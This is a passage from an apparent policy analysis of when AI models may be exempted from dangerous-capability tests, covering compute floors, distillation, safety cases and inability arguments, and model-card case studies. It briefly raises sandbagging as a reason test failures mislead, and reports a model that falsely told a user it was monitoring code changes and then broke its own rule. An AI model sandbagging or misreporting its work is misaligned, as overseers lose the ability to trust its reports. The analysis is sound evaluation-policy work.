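The formula also needs a value for m, and nobody has a good one. The EU and California chose their floors to pick out the most advanced models, and neither law gives an estimate of how much compute a dangerous model needs. A floor may have had no margin on the day it took effect.

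Benchmark floors hold up better here because a new training method that makes a small model more capable also raises its score, so the model crosses the floor however little compute it used. But almost any useful new model will eventually beat a floor based on early 2024 performance. The floor will then exempt almost no new models, and companies will want to raise it. Each increase brings the floor closer to the danger level and weakens the argument that attackers already have something better.

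### Abilities that training compute does not count

Distillation lets a developer stay under a compute floor without giving up much ability. A small "student" model benefits from the training of a large "teacher" without repeating it. Suppose the teacher took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and the student took 5 × 10^24. The teacher is above every legal floor, but the student is at half the EU's floor and a twentieth of California's. The student may still come close to the teacher at whatever skill the developer chose to copy.

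The American statutes do not directly address whether the teacher's compute should count toward the student's total. Both count the original training run and any later changes a developer makes to an existing model, but a student trained from scratch is arguably a new model. The EU counts the "cumulative" compute used in training, which leaves more room to include the teacher's. Even then, a developer that distils a competitor's model may not know how much compute the competitor used.

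A floor based on training compute also leaves out the compute a model uses when it runs. The model can reason for longer before it answers, or make many attempts and keep the most common answer. METR's reference scores for GPT-4o and o1-preview on ProtocolQA already use the most common of 32 answers. A user who can pay for more compute can therefore get better results from an exempt model than expected from its training compute, even long after its release.

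Compute can also overstate a model's ability, since a developer may waste a large training run on poor data. This error matters less because the result is an unnecessary test, and in the EU the developer can ask the Commission to lift the extra duties.

### Revising the floor

Defenders reply that the laws already provide for updating their floors. The EU AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the figure when better algorithms or hardware make it necessary, and the Commission can do so without a new law. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. In New York, the office in charge of the RAISE Act will publish an annual report from 2028, including any updates it recommends.

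The EU's record on updating its threshold is not encouraging so far. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. In October, the EU's Joint Research Centre published six studies on regulating general-purpose models, which covered training-compute thresholds among other topics, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). In February 2026, an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April the Commission had still not committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*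 (2026). The EU amended other parts of the Act during 2026, but in September the threshold in Article 51 was still 10^25.

That figure dates from 2023. If the compute needed for a given ability had fallen threefold a year since then, it would have fallen 27-fold in three years, more than enough to use up a tenfold margin.

The pressure in Europe is to raise the floor. France and Germany wanted a higher one to ease the burden on their own companies, and Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were about to cross the existing one. Raising it makes sense if it is meant to identify the most advanced models, because leading developers use more compute every year. But if it is meant to identify dangerous models, better training methods are a reason to lower it. California's review has the same ambiguity, since the department's task is to keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier". A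 regulator could raise the floor every year to keep up with the frontier and make the exemption less safe each time.

The California Legislature acknowledged part of this problem in SB 53. It found that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

### Pairing compute with benchmark scores

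The better reply is to exempt a model only if it is below both kinds of floor. A distilled model would then have to fall below the benchmark floor as well as the compute floor, and testers could give it plenty of computing time on the benchmarks. This would take a few days of automated testing, which even a small developer can manage. The developer would lose some certainty, because it cannot know a benchmark score before it trains the model. METR's template partly solves this by having developers use the results of earlier models to forecast how much compute would take the next one over a floor.

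The EU partly does this through Article 51, which allows regulators to classify a model on the basis of benchmarks and other indicators, whatever its training compute. But a model trained with more than 10^25 operations falls under the rules automatically, while a capable model below that level escapes them until the Commission or its scientific panel notices it and acts. The Commission would have to notice a distilled model after its developer had already decided not to test it.

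California and New York cannot use benchmark results to bring a model under these rules. If a developer distils a dangerous model with less than 10^26 operations, neither state can cover it without changing the law.

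## The case for testing unless inability has been shown

A compute floor or a comparison with a stronger model gives a developer some reason to expect that a new model is harmless. On the strictest view, that expectation is only a hypothesis, so the developer should test the model on the dangerous task itself and treat it as possibly dangerous until the evidence rules the danger out.

The main argument for this view is that ability is much easier to prove than inability. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, point out that a developer can prove an ability by having the model perform the relevant tasks. A failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, the tester may have used a clumsy prompt, or an advanced model may be sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). A developer that skipped the test because the model looked weak has even less evidence of inability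 than a failed test would provide.

To rule the danger out, the developer needs an inability argument. Clymer and colleagues set a high standard for this argument, requiring that the model be unable to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, including on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. Filters and monitoring therefore can't support an inability argument. A developer that relies on them is instead arguing that it can contain the model, which may be true.

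### METR's two conditions

Under METR's template, a model that crosses one of the floors goes through a "capability evaluation process". Testers look for a task that meets two conditions:

- The dangerous ability seems to require the task, so that a model that can't do the task very likely lacks the ability.
- The model is "robustly" unable to do the task.

METR uses "robustly" to mean that testers still fail after making the kind of effort that a malicious actor with the model's full weights and code might make. That effort could include fine-tuning the model to attempt harmful tasks, finding the prompts and scaffold that suit it best, having several agents work together, and connecting any tools that would help.

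If a harm requires a task that the model can't do, the model can't cause that harm. If the model can do the task, it may still be unable to cause the harm, which usually takes other skills too. Testers then have to look for another required task that the model can't do, or accept that they have not settled the question.

The developer reports what the model robustly cannot do and which abilities it therefore probably lacks. A committee and an outside organisation review the report, ask for more evidence if they want it, and decide which abilities the developer has ruled out. The developer must put the corresponding protections in place for any ability it has not ruled out, or halt development and deployment until it can.

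METR's template calls for these evaluations unless there is already strong reason to think the model lacks the ability. Under the template, comparing the model's general capabilities with those of an already tested model is sometimes enough. The developer has the burden of proof but some choice about how to meet it.

### A harmless example

Suppose a developer wants to show that a model cannot prepare a small company's annual accounts from a box of receipts.

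The testers first ask the model to add up 300 figures without any tools, and it gets the total wrong. This proves very little about whether it can prepare accounts, because it could use a spreadsheet, as a bookkeeper would. Preparing accounts does not require adding the figures without tools, so the first condition is not met.

They then ask the model to sort 100 receipts into business expenses and private purchases. A model working alone can't produce accurate accounts without doing this, so the task meets the first condition. The task would not meet that condition if the developer were worried about a person and a model working together, because the person could sort the receipts and leave the rest to the model. With weapons, too, a model working alone may need a skill that a model helping a person does not.

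The model sorts 58 receipts correctly on its first attempt, when guessing would get about 50. The score rises to 71 after the testers give it the tax rules, show it one receipt at a time and let it look up the suppliers. Finally, they fine-tune it on 2,000 receipts that bookkeepers have already sorted.

If the score jumps to 96, the developer can no longer use this task to argue that the model can't prepare accounts, though it hasn't shown that the model can. If the score stays near 71 however the testers vary the training, and usable accounts would need about 95, the developer has a fairly good argument for inability, with a safety margin of 24 points. The first score of 58 would have looked equally reassuring in both cases. The bookkeepers' time would probably be the largest expense, and a developer in a hurry would be most tempted to leave it out.

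### What a safety case has to establish

Six industries in the UK already use safety cases to make arguments like this. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Clymer and colleagues adapted the format to AI and suggested that the estimated probability of a catastrophe over the period when the model is in use should be below a set limit, such as 0.1%.

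The developer starts by listing the outcomes it considers unacceptable. A red team works out how people or the model itself could cause them. Testing these strategies directly would often be dangerous, so the red team designs safe "proxy tasks" instead. For example, Clymer and colleagues consider a model breaking into a laboratory's servers to steal the weights of a more powerful model. The proxy task is to find weaknesses in a login system when given a list of relevant information. The developer then has to defend five claims.

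| Claim | Evidence for it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A model that fails the proxy tasks cannot carry out the harmful strategies | An analysis of the steps each strategy needs | There is a way to cause the harm without the task |
| The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning | Scores after training on examples of people doing the tasks | The model succeeds |
| Fine-tuning would have revealed the ability if the model had it | Knowledge of when fine-tuning works, which is still limited | There are too few examples, the training goes wrong, or the model would have used a different method from the people it learned from |
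| The model will stay unable while it is in use | Monitoring after release, and forecasts based on training compute | The model learns from its users, or someone trains it further |
| The red team is about as good as real attackers at finding strategies | A study of who the attackers might be, their resources and their motives | Attackers think of a strategy or build a scaffold that the red team missed |

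The claim about fine-tuning is probably the weakest. Clymer and colleagues call training on human demonstrations the gold standard for this purpose, but they concede that nobody understands its assumptions well. They consider it less conclusive when a model fails to learn a task through reinforcement learning, which rewards success. A model that never happens to succeed gets no reward to learn from, even if it could have learned the task from examples.

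The claim about the red team is also hard to defend, because any red team will miss some strategies and is unlikely to find the best scaffold. Clymer and colleagues' main answer is a safety margin. Testers also give the model parts of the dangerous task and easier versions of it, to find out how far it is from succeeding. Clymer and colleagues cite GPT-2, a very weak model by today's standards, as an example of a model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It is difficult to rule out that a better scaffold will make a stronger model dangerous. A developer that controls the weights can instead watch for better scaffolds and withdraw the model if necessary. Once it has published the weights, it can no longer do this, so it needs a margin wide enough to cover every later improvement.

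A developer writing its own safety case has an interest in concluding that its model is safe. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators review "risk cases", which argue that the model is dangerous, alongside safety cases, and that auditors revoke approval if new evidence undermines it. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) applies the inability argument to cyberattacks and refers to established practice in nuclear power, aviation and air traffic control.

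Inability arguments become harder to make as models improve. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will rely on these arguments because the methods are relatively well established, but that arguments about safeguards and trustworthy behaviour will eventually replace them. Clymer and colleagues expect that a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would have some dangerous abilities.

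This is a smaller problem for models being considered for exemption than for frontier models. A model that deserves an exemption is weak, so its developer should still be able to make an inability argument. If the developer tries and can't, it has learned that the model may not be as weak as it looked.

### When nobody can rule the danger out

Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 ASL-3 protections in May 2025 "as a precautionary measure". It had not established that the model could significantly help people with basic training make weapons, but it protected the model as though it could.

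OpenAI similarly classified its GPT-5.6 models as High in biology despite uncertain evidence. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that three of the four tests for that threshold gave results above the level of concern. But two of the tests may have become too easy to be informative, and OpenAI said that laboratory trials might eventually change its conclusion.

The same report explains why a low score would not have shown that the model was incapable. OpenAI had tried various prompts and scaffolds, but it described its results as "a lower bound for potential capabilities". More prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or a different scaffold could reveal greater ability. If the lower bound is 40, the true ability could be 45 or 80. To rule out danger, testers need an upper bound, which they can only approximate by increasing their effort until the score stops rising and then adding a margin.

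OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) is inconsistent about this. It says that OpenAI tested capabilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound", but later repeats that the evaluations gave a lower bound. The second description is accurate, because maximum effort may show the most a model can do by reasoning for longer, but it leaves out what a user could add with a better scaffold or further training.

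Under a precautionary approach, developers can also legitimately skip a test by assuming that the model would fail it and applying the safeguards. Anthropic already protects its leading public models against misuse for known biological weapons by default, and says it has therefore put more work into tests for novel weapons than into improving its older tests. But OpenAI acknowledges that its stricter cyber protections can get in the way of harmless users, which gives a company a commercial reason to prove inability where it can.

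Companies do not always resolve doubt in favour of caution. Anthropic judged that its later model Mythos 5 had not reached the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards in place. On the strictest view, Anthropic should have treated the model as over the threshold, because a case that close is unresolved.

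### Claude Opus 4.8

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026, it had already put Claude Mythos Preview through its full set of evaluations, including expert red-teaming and uplift trials. Because Opus 4.8 was weaker overall than Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave it only automated tests in biology. For chemical weapons, it did no red-teaming of Opus 4.8 and relied on what specialists had found with Mythos Preview.

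Opus 4.8 scored lower than Mythos Preview on most tests. It scored 0.77 and 0.89 on two long virology tasks, where Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94. On virology questions that include images, it scored 0.47 against 0.574. On nine general life-science tests, it scored lower on seven, tied on one and scored higher on one.

In two cases, though, Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview, the model that was supposed to set the upper limit. In one test, a model has to design DNA fragments that get past the screening used by companies that make DNA to order. According to the automated grader, Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens and Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic thinks the grader wrongly penalised a reasonable approach Mythos Preview took, and it does not use this test to decide whether a model has reached a threshold.

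The other test asks a model to predict how well RNA sequences work. Opus 4.8 was slightly better across the whole set (a correlation of 0.786 with the true values, against 0.768). Anthropic then added an analysis of only the top 5% of sequences, the ones a laboratory would develop. Opus 4.8 was much worse on these, with a correlation of -0.029 against 0.214.

Both explanations are plausible, but Anthropic came up with them to explain scores that contradicted its expectations. It had less reason to look for grading errors in the tests where Mythos Preview scored higher. Still, outsiders can judge the explanations only because Anthropic ran the tests and published the results. If it had relied on the comparison alone, nobody would have noticed the discrepancy.

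Anthropic drew different conclusions at its two biological thresholds. For known weapons, it applied its safeguards and did not argue inability, because the results were consistent with significant help to people with basic training. For novel weapons, it carried over its conclusion about Mythos Preview, although it had reworded the threshold since that assessment. The threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" capable teams and now covers models that can stand in for scarce world-class experts. Anthropic considers this a clarification and believes its earlier arguments would hold under either version, but the new wording appears harder for a model to meet, which would make inability easier to argue.

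On automated AI research, Anthropic looked for failures in about 5,600 sessions in which its staff had used Opus 4.8. In one, the model repeatedly told a user that it was monitoring some code changes when nothing was monitoring them. After the user corrected it, the model wrote itself a rule about this, then broke the rule several times. A system that could replace a research engineer would presumably have to do better, so the example comes close to meeting METR's first condition. It doesn't meet the second, because it comes from everyday use rather than a serious effort to make the model succeed. A scaffold that restarted the monitoring automatically might have solved the problem.

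Anthropic made a similar comparison in July. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the new model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed.

### GPT-5.6 Luna

OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 family in July 2026. Its three members are Sol, the flagship; Terra, which is cheaper; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI treated all three as High in both biology and cybersecurity. It had never before given that classification to the smaller, faster members of a model family.

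The cyber result came from testing Luna itself. OpenAI used 63 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. It chose them because an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, rarely solved them. Luna did better than GPT-5.4 and worse than GPT-5.5 and Terra, but its score was above the level that indicates High capability.

OpenAI did not test Luna as thoroughly as Sol. Its conclusions about Luna rest on a mixture of direct tests and comparison:

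| Threshold | Evidence from Luna | OpenAI's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| High, biology | Question sets on laboratory and virology problems | Treated as High, as a precaution |
| High, cybersecurity | Capture-the-flag challenges and attacks on web applications | High |
| Critical, biology | No published scores | Not Critical; the published scores are Sol's |
| Critical, cybersecurity | Weaker than Sol on the capture-the-flag challenges | Not Critical, because Sol was not |

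The cyber comparison is fairly strong. OpenAI gave Sol a lot of computing time to find and exploit flaws in widely used, well-defended software. Sol worked for days and found credible leads, but it never produced a complete working attack. OpenAI applied this result to Terra and Luna because they were smaller and did worse on related tests. Luna also performed at about the level of GPT-5.4, well behind Sol, on a benchmark that requires turning known flaws into working attacks.

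The case is weaker in biology. OpenAI published scores for Sol on three tests of protein and DNA design, all below the level of concern, and concluded that none of the three models was Critical. It gave no scores for Luna or Terra and did not explain why Sol's results should apply to them. The outside organisations that tested GPT-5.6 before release, including SecureBio, Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute, reported only on Sol. When OpenAI updated Luna for ChatGPT in August, it reported that the new version scored above the level of concern on three of the four biology tests for High.

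Luna is good evidence against exempting a model because it is small or cheap. Until July, OpenAI's record would have supported such a rule, since none of its small models had reached High alongside a larger sibling. Luna does not count against properly made comparisons between models, because Sol was itself above the High threshold and so OpenAI could not have used it to show that Luna was below.

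### A cheap test for every release

A stronger version of this position would require developers to run at least a cheap, direct test of the dangerous skill on every model before releasing it, however weak it looks. Examples include Luna's capture-the-flag challenges and the automated biology tests on Opus 4.8. A company would still save its uplift trials and expert red-teaming for its strongest model.

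The objection is that even tests that take little effort add up. A company may release many versions of a model in a year, and each test takes staff time, delays the release and produces results to interpret. Both surprising scores for Opus 4.8 needed investigation. Testers who spend time on twenty weak models may also examine the strongest one less thoroughly, as Anthropic's experience with its old three-month schedule suggests.

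This is a serious objection to requiring a full inability argument for every release, but it has much less force against automated tests. Once a company has built a question set or a collection of hacking challenges for its strongest model, it can run the same software on a weaker one, and the Frontier Model Forum estimates that such work takes days. Those days of testing also provide information that deeper testing of the strongest model cannot. For example, OpenAI could not have learned from more work on Sol whether Luna was above the High threshold.

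A more worrying possibility is that developers will read too much into low scores. A high score on a low-effort test is good evidence that a model needs a closer look, but a low score is only a lower bound on what the model can do and falls well short of an inability argument. In the accounts example, a developer that stopped at 58 would have cleared a model that could reach 96 with fine-tuning. The requirement would do harm if companies treated a low score as a reason to stop testing.

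Small developers could manage the cheap test but would mostly be unable to make the full inability argument. A start-up can run a public biology benchmark in an afternoon, but it probably can't hire a red team as skilled as real attackers or pay experts to write the demonstrations needed for fine-tuning. METR's template already requires the full argument only above the floors.

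## Whether a weaker model overall is weaker at the dangerous task

Ranking models by general benchmark score does not always give the same order as ranking them by how much they could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. If it did, developers would hardly need cheap tests of the dangerous skill. How far they can rely on the general score depends on how often the two rankings differ for the models they actually compare, which are usually close relatives released a few months apart.

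### How closely the rankings agree

Researchers often measure the agreement between two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 when the orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and -1 when one is the reverse of the other.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared general ability with dangerous knowledge in 26 chat models. They combined each model's scores on twelve general benchmarks into a single number using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models. This number captured about 71% of the variation in scores. They then compared it with the models' results on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help an attacker.

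| WMDP subject | Rank correlation with general ability | Rank correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.875 | 0.911 |
| Chemistry | 0.811 | 0.830 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.860 | 0.857 |

Ren and colleagues report these figures as negative numbers because they count dangerous knowledge as a loss of safety. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 0.815 between SAT and ACT math scores, from two American college admission tests that measure much the same thing. So in 2024 a model's general score, or even its training compute, was a good guide to its knowledge of weapons and hacking.

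Size alone was less reliable. Falcon 40B had a lower general score than Llama-3 8B, a model with a fifth as many parameters.

Later studies of more and newer models found the same pattern among general benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variation. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) put the figure at 79.4% for a recent set of frontier models. Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between those in different categories.

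These three studies were not designed to measure dangerous skills, so they support the exemption rules only indirectly. Some evidence on cyberattacks is more direct. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of cyber task that models can complete, and its estimate of the doubling time is close to the 4.2 months that METR found for software tasks in general. The best models have therefore improved at hacking about as fast as at programming. But an individual model can still be much better at one than the other, even when both skills improve at the same rate across the industry.

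Even when one general factor dominates, some skills can be barely related. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that one factor explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. Yet the correlation between HumanEval, which tests writing short programs, and MMLU-Pro, which tests difficult academic knowledge, was only 0.04. Some of the paper's pairwise correlations may come from as few as five models, so this one could be a fluke.

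Nobody is sure why the scores are correlated. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) offers two explanations. Models may have an underlying general ability, something like IQ in people, or companies may work on every domain before each release, for example by buying training data for each one. The difference matters for exemptions. If there is a general ability, a model that is weak overall will tend to be weak at the dangerous task, whatever its developer intended. If the correlation comes from companies' habits, the correlation won't hold for any company that trains a model differently.

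### Why a close pair can come out in the wrong order

Even a correlation of 0.88 leaves a lot of uncertainty about two similar models. A simple calculation shows how much. Let G be a model's general score and D its score on the dangerous task, both measured in standard deviations from the average. If the correlation between them is r, and the scores follow a bell curve, then

D = rG + √(1 − r²) × E

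where E is everything about the model's dangerous skill that its general score does not predict. Now take two models whose general scores differ by d. The chance that the weaker one is better at the dangerous task is

Φ(−rd / √(2(1 − r²)))

where Φ gives the area under the bell curve to the left of a point. With r at 0.88, which corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.87, the chances are as follows.

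| Gap in general score (standard deviations) | Chance that the weaker model is better at the dangerous task |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 26% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.4% |

In Ren and colleagues' data, a standard deviation works out at about 2.9 points on their scale of general ability. Llama-3 70B scored 4.58 and Gemma-1.1 2B scored -4.07, a gap of about three standard deviations, so the smaller model is very unlikely to know more about weapons. But Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, about a tenth of a standard deviation above Llama-3 70B, so general scores are hardly better than chance at predicting which of those two knows more.

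Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own figures. Models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test, which inflates the correlation between benchmarks when the models span a long period. METR's measure of task length, for example, covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. A developer comparing this month's model with last spring's is looking at a far narrower range, where the correlation is lower.

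A wrong order does not necessarily lead to a miss, because a wide safety margin can absorb a fairly poor ranking.

It can also be hard to tell a real reversal from chance. Peters (2025) ran models on five sets of hacking and command-line tasks and found that o4-mini slightly outperformed OpenAI's larger o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had only one attempt at each task, and Peters thought noise was the most likely explanation. A reader of the study disagreed, pointing out that o4-mini matched or beat o3 on most science and mathematics benchmarks because companies can run reinforcement learning faster and more cheaply on small models. If the reader is right, o4-mini was smaller than o3 but not much weaker overall. Either way, a developer that excused o4-mini from testing because o3 was bigger would have assumed a gap in ability that did not appear in the results.

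Some models that are weaker overall are clearly stronger at particular tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits a single capability number to each model and finds that this number predicts most scores well, but acknowledges that one model may lead in coding and trail in understanding images. It cites an analysis that found a second pattern in the scores, which its author named "Claudiness". Models with this pattern, including many Claude models, are strong at coding but poor at vision and mathematics.

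### Knowing about attacks and carrying them out

WMDP measures what a model knows, but most serious harms require the model to use that knowledge. Amazon's tests show that a model can know more without being much better at practical tasks. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reported that the company's new flagship knew more about cybersecurity than its predecessor, Nova Pro, but was no better at capture-the-flag challenges. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reported that a smaller model matched or slightly beat earlier flagships on general cyber knowledge, with scores above 85%. On 40 practical challenges, it improved mostly on those rated easy or very easy.

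Chemistry has the same problem. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives WMDP chemistry scores between 58.6% and 78.2% for the models it compares, and cautions that higher accuracy does not by itself show that a model can make chemical weapons. The strong correlations from 2024 are therefore better evidence of how models perform on exam questions than of what they could do in an attack.

Hacking also requires separate skills, since an attacker has to find a flaw in some software and then build an exploit, a working method of taking advantage of it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that models improve at these two tasks at different rates. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them about exploits, into a single index. On that index, Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with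 a plausible range of three to thirteen months. There was weaker evidence that it was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. A start-up called AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities.

So a small model might be close to the frontier at finding flaws but far behind it at exploiting them. A developer that exempts the model from cyber tests has to know which of these skills its threshold depends on.

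Epoch AI also found that people had underestimated the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, partly because many of the tests they used were nearly saturated. A benchmark is saturated when many models score close to the maximum, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists saturation as a common weakness of AI testing. Saturation is especially risky for exemptions, because a developer may conclude that a new model is "no stronger" than its reference model only because both have reached the top of the scale.

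### Google's Flash models

When Google excused Gemini 3 Flash from a risk test in December 2025, it called the model "less capable" than Gemini 3 Pro. It dropped that description for the Flash models it released in 2026, several of which beat their reference model on most published benchmarks.

| Model | Model card published | Evidence on severe risks | Extra cyber testing reported |
|---|---|---|---|
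| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Full assessment | Yes |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | Comparison with 3.1 Pro | Yes |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | Comparison with 3.1 Pro | Yes |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | July 2026 | Comparison with 3.1 Pro | No |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | Full assessment | Covered by the full assessment |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | Comparison with 3.7 Flash | No |

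Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the reference model stayed below every critical capability level. Google also sets lower alert thresholds, which are meant to leave a "safety buffer" until the next full test. The reference model stayed below these in every domain except cybersecurity, where it had already used up that buffer, so Google tested that domain further.

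Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) gives 13 results for both that model and 3.1 Pro, and neither model was ahead on all of them. Flash did better on ten, including tests of using tools, working in a computer terminal and analysing finances. It trailed on one test of long documents and two of reasoning: Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert academic questions (40.2% against 44.4%), and the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 (72.1% against 77.1%).

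By July the results favored Flash even more. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) gives ten results for both 3.6 Flash and 3.1 Pro, and 3.6 Flash was ahead on all of them. It scored 63.9% against 42.6% on MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, and 49% against 12% on DeepSWE, which consists of long software projects. The published results did not include the two reasoning tests on which 3.5 Flash had trailed. Google nevertheless described 3.1 Pro as its "most generally capable model" at the time.

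Google justified the exemption by saying that these gains lay outside the areas its framework covers. It acknowledged that 3.6 Flash "excels at agents and coding" but found no "material increases in performance" in its risk domains, wording that follows the framework's rule on when to test again. This argument is quite convincing for biology, since a model does not learn virology by getting better at fixing software. It is less convincing for machine-learning research, which is one of Google's risk domains and closely related to what MLE-Bench measures.

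Google could reply that its critical levels in that domain concern accelerating or automating AI research, which takes much more than good engineering. But outsiders can't check whether the gain was material. Google had tested 3.1 Pro on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, and compared the result with its alert threshold, but it published no such score on the card for 3.6 Flash. It referred to "our assessments", so it may well have run further tests, but the only extra testing it reported was in cybersecurity.

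Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) uses almost the same sentence to justify an exemption, but this one is much easier to defend. Flash-Lite scored 54.0% on terminal tasks, compared with 73.8% for 3.1 Pro, and was also slightly behind on MLE-Bench. Here the general ranking supports the exemption, though Google did not report any extra cyber testing this time.

### What the test of Gemini 3.7 Flash revealed

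Google built Gemini 3.7 Flash on 3.6 Flash and gave it a full assessment. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), the model reached no critical level and none of the lower "tracked" levels. Google found that it could complete individual coding tasks in machine-learning research but could not link them into a whole project without human help.

This makes it very likely that the earlier exemptions did no harm. Gemini 3.7 Flash beat 3.6 Flash on every benchmark on its card except one about reading charts. On LABBench2, a set of realistic biology research tasks, it scored 82.1% against 76.1%. If the stronger model was below the critical levels, the weaker one almost certainly was too. This comparison is better than Google's original one because the tested model was ahead in a relevant domain as well as in general.

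But the assessment also found that Gemini 3.7 Flash reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The results for 3.1 Pro would not have predicted this, since that model had stayed below the threshold. During red-teaming, some experts got accurate and usable information for every stage of both scenarios Google tested. Google still placed the model below the critical level because average scores were modest and experts had to steer it explicitly to get certain details.

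There are at least three possible explanations:

- The training that turned 3.6 Flash into 3.7 Flash may have produced the increase.
- An earlier Flash model may already have reached the alert threshold in May or July, without a full assessment to detect it.
- The tests may have changed. Google assessed 3.7 Flash under a newer version of its framework, and it had assessed 3.1 Pro mainly in Deep Think, a special mode for longer reasoning.

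If 3.6 Flash had already reached the threshold, Google was wrong to find no material increase in that domain, even though the model was safe to release. The published results are not enough to determine which explanation is correct. The buffer worked as Google intended, because a full test detected that the series had reached an alert threshold before a critical level. But this depended on Google choosing to test 3.7 Flash instead of exempting a fourth model from testing on the basis of 3.1 Pro.

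The exemption that followed is harder to defend. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) exempts the new model because 3.7 Flash reached no tracked or critical level and 3.8 Flash was not materially better in the risk domains. By then, no buffer remained for either cyberattacks or weapons. Google had treated a cybersecurity alert as a reason to test two Flash models further in May and July, but in September it reported no extra testing in either domain, despite alerts in both.

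Gemini 3.8 Flash also did 5.4 percentage points worse than its predecessor on an automated check of safety policies in languages other than English. The check covers ordinary content rules, not weapons. But a comparison between two models depends on the new one's safeguards being no weaker, and this result is a small sign that they may be weaker.

### A strong model that is weaker at exploits

Claude Opus 5 has the opposite profile. Anthropic found it comparable to its top models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on many general evaluations, and ahead on some. In one cyber test on open-source software, it was nearly level with Mythos 5 at finding flaws (79.4% and 80%, respectively; Quartz, 2026), but it produced a working exploit in only 4 of the challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5.

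Anthropic chose not to train Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks, and SecurityWeek reported that the company presented the gap as a deliberate result. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, suspects that size also matters, because larger models may gain more on the most complex and dangerous tasks than on everyday ones.

If size is the main cause of the gap, small models will tend to lag most at the tasks that worry people, which helps the case for exempting them. If training is the cause, the gap depends on a decision that the developer could reverse in its next model.

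Both may be partly true, but skill at exploits still rose with general ability. Opus 5 was much better at exploits than Opus 4.8, although Anthropic had withheld cyber training from both. In a test on the Firefox browser with its usual defences switched off, Opus 5 produced full exploits in 52.4% of trials, Opus 4.8 in 8.8% and Mythos 5 in 88.4%, according to figures from Anthropic's system card that the security company NeuralTrust reproduced. Anthropic attributes the improvement to general gains. Leaving a skill out of training therefore apparently holds it back only for a while.

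The comparison was less clear in biology. On automated tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 and occasionally slightly better, but Anthropic judged Mythos 5 stronger in biology because of additional evidence. An inexpensive automated test may not correctly rank two models of similar ability, even when it tests the dangerous subject directly.

Researchers have also separated dangerous knowledge from general ability on purpose. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an "unlearning" method that lowered models' scores on WMDP while largely preserving their other abilities.

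A screen that used only general scores would overestimate Opus 5's skill at exploits and might raise a false alarm. It would also miss a model that had poor general scores but intensive training in one dangerous skill.

### Models that general benchmarks cannot rank

A general score is meaningless for some biological models. A model trained on DNA or protein sequences predicts and generates sequences. It can't answer a history question or fix a program, so it can't be ranked on such tasks. It may still be better than any chatbot at predicting what a mutation will do.

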